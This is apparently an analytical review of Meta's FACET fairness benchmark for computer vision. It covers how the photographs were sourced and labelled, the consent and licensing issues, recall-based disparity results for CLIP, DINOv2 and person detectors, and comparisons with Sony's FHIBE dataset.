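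The checks also revealed serious problems with paid data collection. Sony discarded 5,855 images because of problems with consent or copyright forms, and another 3,848 because the sender might not have been the person pictured. Xiang and colleagues suspect that higher pay for hard-to-recruit groups, such as older people, encouraged some of the fraud. In a final sample of 400 people who had passed the earlier checks, they found pictures of 14 online and removed them, so a few similar cases probably remain among the people not sampled. In its documents, Meta says that human validators checked the v2 data, but it gives no comparable figures.

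Xiang and colleagues fairly criticize Meta for giving no details of how it obtained consent for v2. Their other main criticism, that v2 shows only people's heads and shoulders, appears to be wrong. Porgali and colleagues list "full body visible" among the activity labels and describe asking some participants to turn all the way round. Elobaid used those labels to test whether models could tell when a full body was in view.

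Xiang and colleagues also call FHIBE "the first of its kind". If that means the first public dataset of paid, consenting people made for testing bias, it isn't true, because Meta had released v2 more than two years earlier. They themselves list both Casual Conversations datasets as consent-based. Their narrower claim, that FHIBE is the first public dataset of this kind with consensual images from the European Union, is more convincing. FHIBE has detailed outlines of faces and bodies, which v2 lacks, so researchers can use it for tasks such as measuring how accurately a model traces a person. But v2 has almost three times as many people, and FHIBE has no sound, so researchers can't use it to test speech recognition.

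FHIBE's detailed labels can sometimes show why a disparity occurs. Face detectors did better on people who use "she" than on people who use "he", and for one detector, RetinaFace, this was partly because more of the men were bald. Software that finds whole people in a picture was more accurate for darker skin on FHIBE but more accurate for lighter skin on FACET. When Xiang and colleagues limited their analysis of one of these detectors, Faster R-CNN, to FHIBE images where most of the body was visible, they found no statistically significant difference by skin tone.

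## FACET (2023): a fairness test built on existing photographs

FAIR built FACET (FAirness in Computer Vision EvaluaTion) to test programs that have to find a person in a busy street or tell a nurse from a doctor, and released it in August 2023. The Casual Conversations videos mostly show people talking to a camera, which suits tests of face and speech software but not these tasks. FACET has 31,702 photographs, with labels for 49,551 people, taken from SA-1B, a collection of 11 million photographs that FAIR had used to train Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects in pictures.

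### Finding and labelling the photographs

Every person in FACET belongs to at least one of 52 classes, such as nurse, guitarist or backpacker. To choose the classes, Gustafson and colleagues started with every kind of person listed in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. After removing offensive terms, they had 1,239 candidates. They kept mainly jobs, sports and hobbies, which are easier to see in a photograph than, say, whether someone is a mother. Each class also needed at least 500 examples in ImageNet-21k, a large set of labelled images, so that researchers can test models trained on ImageNet-21k without adapting them.

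Meta's researchers found pictures by searching the captions and tags of about 6 million photographs for words related to each category of person, such as "flute" for flutists. They did not use an image classifier to choose the pictures, because one that failed to recognize female carpenters, for example, would have kept them out of the test.

Annotators then discarded about 80% of the candidates, including any picture with more than five people who matched the classes. In the remaining pictures, they drew a box around each matching person and chose a class, plus a second one if necessary (a singer with a guitar is both a singer and a guitarist). Three annotators judged each person's skin tone on the Monk scale. Each had to mark at least two neighbouring tones, and the published label is the tally of all their marks. Annotators also labelled 69,000 of SA-1B's outlines as a person, hair or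 clothing.

FACET has 13 attributes. Besides skin tone, perceived gender presentation and perceived age group (under 25, 25 to 65, over 65), they cover hair colour, hair type, facial hair, headscarves, caps, eyewear, face masks, tattoos, lighting and how much of the person is visible. Only skin tone had three annotators, so the gender and age labels seem to rest on one person's judgement.

### The people in the photographs

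FAIR had no direct contact with the people pictured. According to *Segment Anything* (2023), it licensed the photographs from an outside company, which gave assurances about "notices and consents as required from individuals". Because of the words "as required", the assurances might not cover pictures that the company thought needed no consent, such as street scenes. The documentation gives no information about whether anyone paid the people shown.

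FAIR blurred faces and licence plates before releasing SA-1B, and the dataset's terms forbid users to try to identify anyone. Users can report a picture by email and ask FAIR to remove it. As with FFHQ's opt-out, this helps only people who know they are in the dataset.

FACET added labels for skin tone, age and gender presentation to nearly 50,000 people in photographs from SA-1B. When FAIR released SA-1B a few months earlier, it stated that the collection did not sort people into groups. Even people who had agreed to be photographed probably did not expect to be labeled this way. Sony made its FHIBE dataset partly to avoid using people's images without their consent.

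Blurring faces protects privacy, but it probably makes the labels less reliable. If annotators worked from the released pictures, they had to judge age and gender largely from hair, clothes and posture. FAIR used RetinaFace to find the faces to blur. That detector performed worse on men in FHIBE, so it may have left more men's faces than women's visible.

### The annotators

An outside company supplied the annotators. Meta called them experts, but Biometric Update's *Meta suggests an AI computer vision fairness standard* pointed out that Meta had not explained the term. According to the research paper, though, annotators had to pass training for each stage by matching FAIR's prepared answers for sample pictures. For example, their boxes needed an IoU of at least 0.85 with FAIR's own.

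Gustafson and colleagues wanted a varied group of annotators, partly because a person's own skin tone can affect how they see other people's. They recruited in the United States, Colombia, Egypt, Kenya, the Philippines, Taiwan and, according to an appendix, Spain. For the skin tone stage, they relaxed the English requirement and translated the instructions into Spanish. But the training may have reduced this variety, because annotators who consistently saw skin tones differently from FAIR's team could have failed it. Pass rates did differ between regions.

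The annotators received an hourly wage that varied by country, but Gustafson and colleagues do not give the amounts. The instructions said the labels would help check computer vision models for bias, but FAIR did not tell the annotators how it would release the data. They cannot withdraw their labels.

FACET's licence is stricter than those of the two Casual Conversations datasets, which allow some training. Meta's *FACET Dataset* (2023) limits use of the images and labels to measuring robustness and fairness for non-commercial research. That seems to stop a company from using FACET to check a product before selling it, which is a pity, because a bias test could do the most good then.

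### Recall as the measure

Gustafson and colleagues measure how much of each group a model recognises, and subtract:

disparity = recall for group 1 − recall for group 2

CLIP, for example, recognised 17.6% of the public speakers who looked under 25 and 30.6% of those who looked over 65, so the disparity is 17.6 − 30.6 = −13 percentage points. A disparity of zero means the model does equally well on both groups. The paper puts the dividing line between the two groups at 1, but this must be a mistake, since it also gives a perfectly fair model a score of 0.

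FACET uses recall because false positives are hard to assign to a group. If a detector labels a coat stand as a person, for example, there is no age or skin tone to record. It also calculates the disparity separately for each class, because a model with higher recall for women in one job and for men in another could look fair on average.

However, recall does not penalize a model for applying a label too freely. A model that called every woman a nurse would have perfect recall on female nurses. CLIP shows signs of a milder version of this problem. Its recall for retailers is 17 points higher for people perceived as female, but it also wrongly labels them as retailers more often, by 3.8 points. Some of the higher recall may come from CLIP applying the label more freely to people perceived as female.

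### Recognising occupations

For the main test of CLIP, they used about 21,000 photographs with only one labelled person. They compared two groups only if each had at least 50 examples in a class. The largest gaps by perceived gender presentation, in percentage points, were:

| Better for people perceived as female | Gap | Better for people perceived as male | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dancer | 21.7 | Gardener | 16.4 |
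| Retailer | 17.0 | Craftsman | 13.6 |
| Reporter | 16.0 | Labourer | 10.3 |
| Nurse | 12.9 | Skateboarder | 8.8 |
| Student | 12.8 | Person praying | 8.8 |

Some of these gaps match stereotypes about who does which job, but differences in the photographs could also contribute. For example, if more of the women are ballet dancers and more of the men are break-dancers, the gap for dancers may arise because CLIP recognises ballet more easily than break-dancing. That gap is much too large to be due to chance, but some of the smaller ones could be. CLIP did 4 points better on male guitarists, but the whole dataset has only 87 guitarists perceived as female, too few to rule out chance.

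Meta also used FACET to test its own vision model, DINOv2. *Evaluating the fairness of computer vision models* (Meta, 2023) reports that DINOv2 recognised nurses perceived as female more often than nurses perceived as male, by 16.9 points. The gap was 21.4 points for SEERv2, a model trained on unsorted Instagram pictures, and 23.9 for OpenCLIP, trained on images from the web. The nurse result alone makes DINOv2 look better on gender than it is, because across all classes its gender gaps were slightly larger than OpenCLIP's. Its gaps by age and skin tone were smaller.

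Meta suggested that DINOv2 had picked up bias from ImageNet, which the model's developers had used to guide their choice of training pictures. On the same day, Meta changed DINOv2's licence to allow commercial use. Companies can therefore build products on the model but apparently can't use FACET to repeat Meta's fairness check on those products.

### Finding people

Detecting people is a simpler task than identifying their occupations. Gustafson and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN, a detector that Sony later tested on FHIBE. When its box had to match the annotators' box with an IoU of at least 0.75, it found 85.0% of people with the lightest Monk tone and 80.4% of those with the darkest. At the looser threshold of 0.5, the figures were 98.4% and 96.5%.

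Most of the gap at 0.75 therefore comes from less accurate boxes rather than missed people. The gap at 0.5 is smaller but still matters, because the detector missed 3.5% of the people with the darkest skin, about twice the rate of 1.6% for those with the lightest. DETR, another detector, had narrower gaps of 3.2 points at 0.75 and 0.8 points at 0.5.

They then divided people by hair type as well, comparing the three lightest tones with the three darkest. The recall figures are percentages:

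| Hair type | Lighter skin, IoU 0.75 | Darker skin, IoU 0.75 | Lighter skin, IoU 0.5 | Darker skin, IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadlocks | 94.8 | 85.7 | 97.9 | 98.1 |
| Bald | 87.8 | 77.5 | 99.0 | 96.7 |
| Coily | 87.3 | 80.9 | 98.2 | 98.5 |
| Curly | 84.7 | 83.7 | 98.5 | 99.2 |
| Wavy | 85.5 | 84.8 | 98.6 | 99.1 |
| Straight | 84.8 | 85.6 | 98.4 | 99.1 |

For people with dreadlocks, the gap is 94.8 − 85.7 = 9.1 points at the strict threshold. At the loose threshold it is −0.2, slightly in favour of darker skin. Gustafson and colleagues describe this as a fifty-fold increase, but a multiple of a number so close to zero means little. The sample is also small. Only 296 people in FACET, across all skin tones, have dreadlocks. If each of the two groups had 100 people, the margin of error on the difference would be about 8 points either way, almost as large as the gap.

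The result for bald people is stronger evidence because the gap is larger (10.3 points), it does not reverse at the loose threshold, and FACET includes about 1,000 bald people.

The last two columns show that the detector found slightly more of the darker-skinned people for every hair type except bald, yet over the whole dataset it missed more people with the darkest skin. The extra misses must be mostly among bald people and the 45% of people whose hair type annotators could not determine. Many of those were presumably wearing hats or standing far away, so how people were dressed or photographed may explain part of the gap.

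Occupation could also affect the gap. FACET has 560 law officers and 112 labourers among people marked with the lightest skin tone, and 74 law officers and 136 labourers among those marked with the darkest. People may be harder to detect on a building site than at a police parade. In Sony's test, the gap was not significant when most of the body was visible, which may also point to differences between the photographs. The gap on FACET is real, but it is unclear how much of it skin tone itself causes.

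Some of the paper's other examples are extreme cases. Detic, a detector that looks for whatever the user names, found 55.3% of younger-looking backpackers and 35.3% of older-looking ones at an IoU of 0.5. The researchers picked this class because the gap was among the largest. Detic found more of the older-looking trumpeters (45.5%) than the younger-looking ones (26.7%). Its average across classes was also slightly higher for older-looking people, although several classes had no figure for them.

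### Who is in the data, and how good the labels are

Annotators perceived 67% of the people in FACET as male and 21% as female. They could not tell the gender of most of the rest, and labelled only 95 people as non-binary. About 5% of people appeared to be over 65. The darkest Monk skin tone appears in the labels of 3% of people, compared with 54% for tone 4. Someone studying older women with dark skin in a particular job, for instance, will find few examples.

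Skin tone is also marked "unknown" for 37% of people, which means that at least one annotator was unsure. These people may still have skin tone labels, because annotators in doubt could mark "cannot be determined" along with the likely tones. Excluding these people could affect a researcher's results.

The gender labels may also contain errors. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, trained a classifier to label perceived gender in a huge collection of web images. It agreed with 95% of the labels in another dataset, Phase, but only 90% of those in FACET, and they suspect that some of FACET's labels are wrong. Blurred faces could also contribute to the lower agreement, since they make gender harder for a classifier to label too.

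Labeling errors would matter because FACET has so many more men than women. If annotators randomly swapped a tenth of the labels for 300 people who look male and 100 who look female, the "female" group would have 90 women and 30 men, so a quarter of it would be mislabeled. The "male" group would have 270 men and 10 women. A true gap of 20 points between men and women would show up as about 14. Random errors would make models look fairer than they are. If annotators instead tended to assume that a nurse with a blurred face was a woman, the errors could distort the results in either direction.

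### Reception and later use

The press mostly reported the launch without judging the dataset. Axios' *Meta releases tool to detect computer vision bias* included a statement from Meta's chief ethicist, Chloe Bakalar, about harm to marginalized communities, and SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases FACET dataset for evaluating AI fairness* (2023) explained how to use it. OODA Loop's *Meta releases a data set to probe computer vision models for biases*, a brief based on TechCrunch's report, was less enthusiastic, noting that such benchmarks "aren't new" and that Meta had released one itself several years earlier. That earlier dataset, Casual Conversations, has no occupation labels, so researchers could not have used it to find the gap for nurses.

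Researchers have since used FACET mainly to test methods for reducing bias. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for models such as CLIP, which turn images and phrases into lists of numbers. The method compares the numbers for phrases such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor", finds the direction that separates them, and shrinks that part of the model's output. It involves no training, so it complies with FACET's ban on training. The paper correctly describes the gender labels as perceived, but leaves out people labelled non-binary or unknown.

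*Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (2026) also used FACET only for testing, on pictures unlike those the researchers had developed their method for. The method balanced image search results by gender better than earlier methods did, but it helped less with age. The researchers blame distance, low resolution and hidden faces, and SA-1B's blurring probably made this worse. They call the labels "Gender" and "Age", which could lead readers to think that FACET records people's real ages.

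*Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to breaking the licence. The team used CLIP to produce a shortlist of possible occupations for each picture, designed to include the right one 90% of the time. They then gave the shortlist to a second model, Qwen2.5-VL, to help it choose. When they used the same cut-off for everyone, the shortlists helped one age group about 9% more than another. The difference rose to 38% when they used a separate cut-off for each age group, which was meant to make the shortlists equally reliable for all.

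They set these cut-offs on one part of FACET and tested them on the rest. Choosing cut-offs from the labels probably isn't training, because it doesn't change the model itself, but it arguably goes beyond measurement and evaluation, the only uses the licence allows. They also write "age" instead of "perceived age" and treat "unknown" as a fourth age group. CLIP's accuracy differed by 22.2 points between the best and worst groups, and if "unknown" was one of them, the gap may have more to do with unclear pictures than with age.

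*FairLens* (2026) says FACET covers different groups better than earlier datasets, but criticizes this kind of test for focusing mainly on recognition and perception. Newer models can also answer questions about people, and *FairLens* tests whether they make unsupported judgements from a face. FACET's photographs would be of little use for that because they are blurred.
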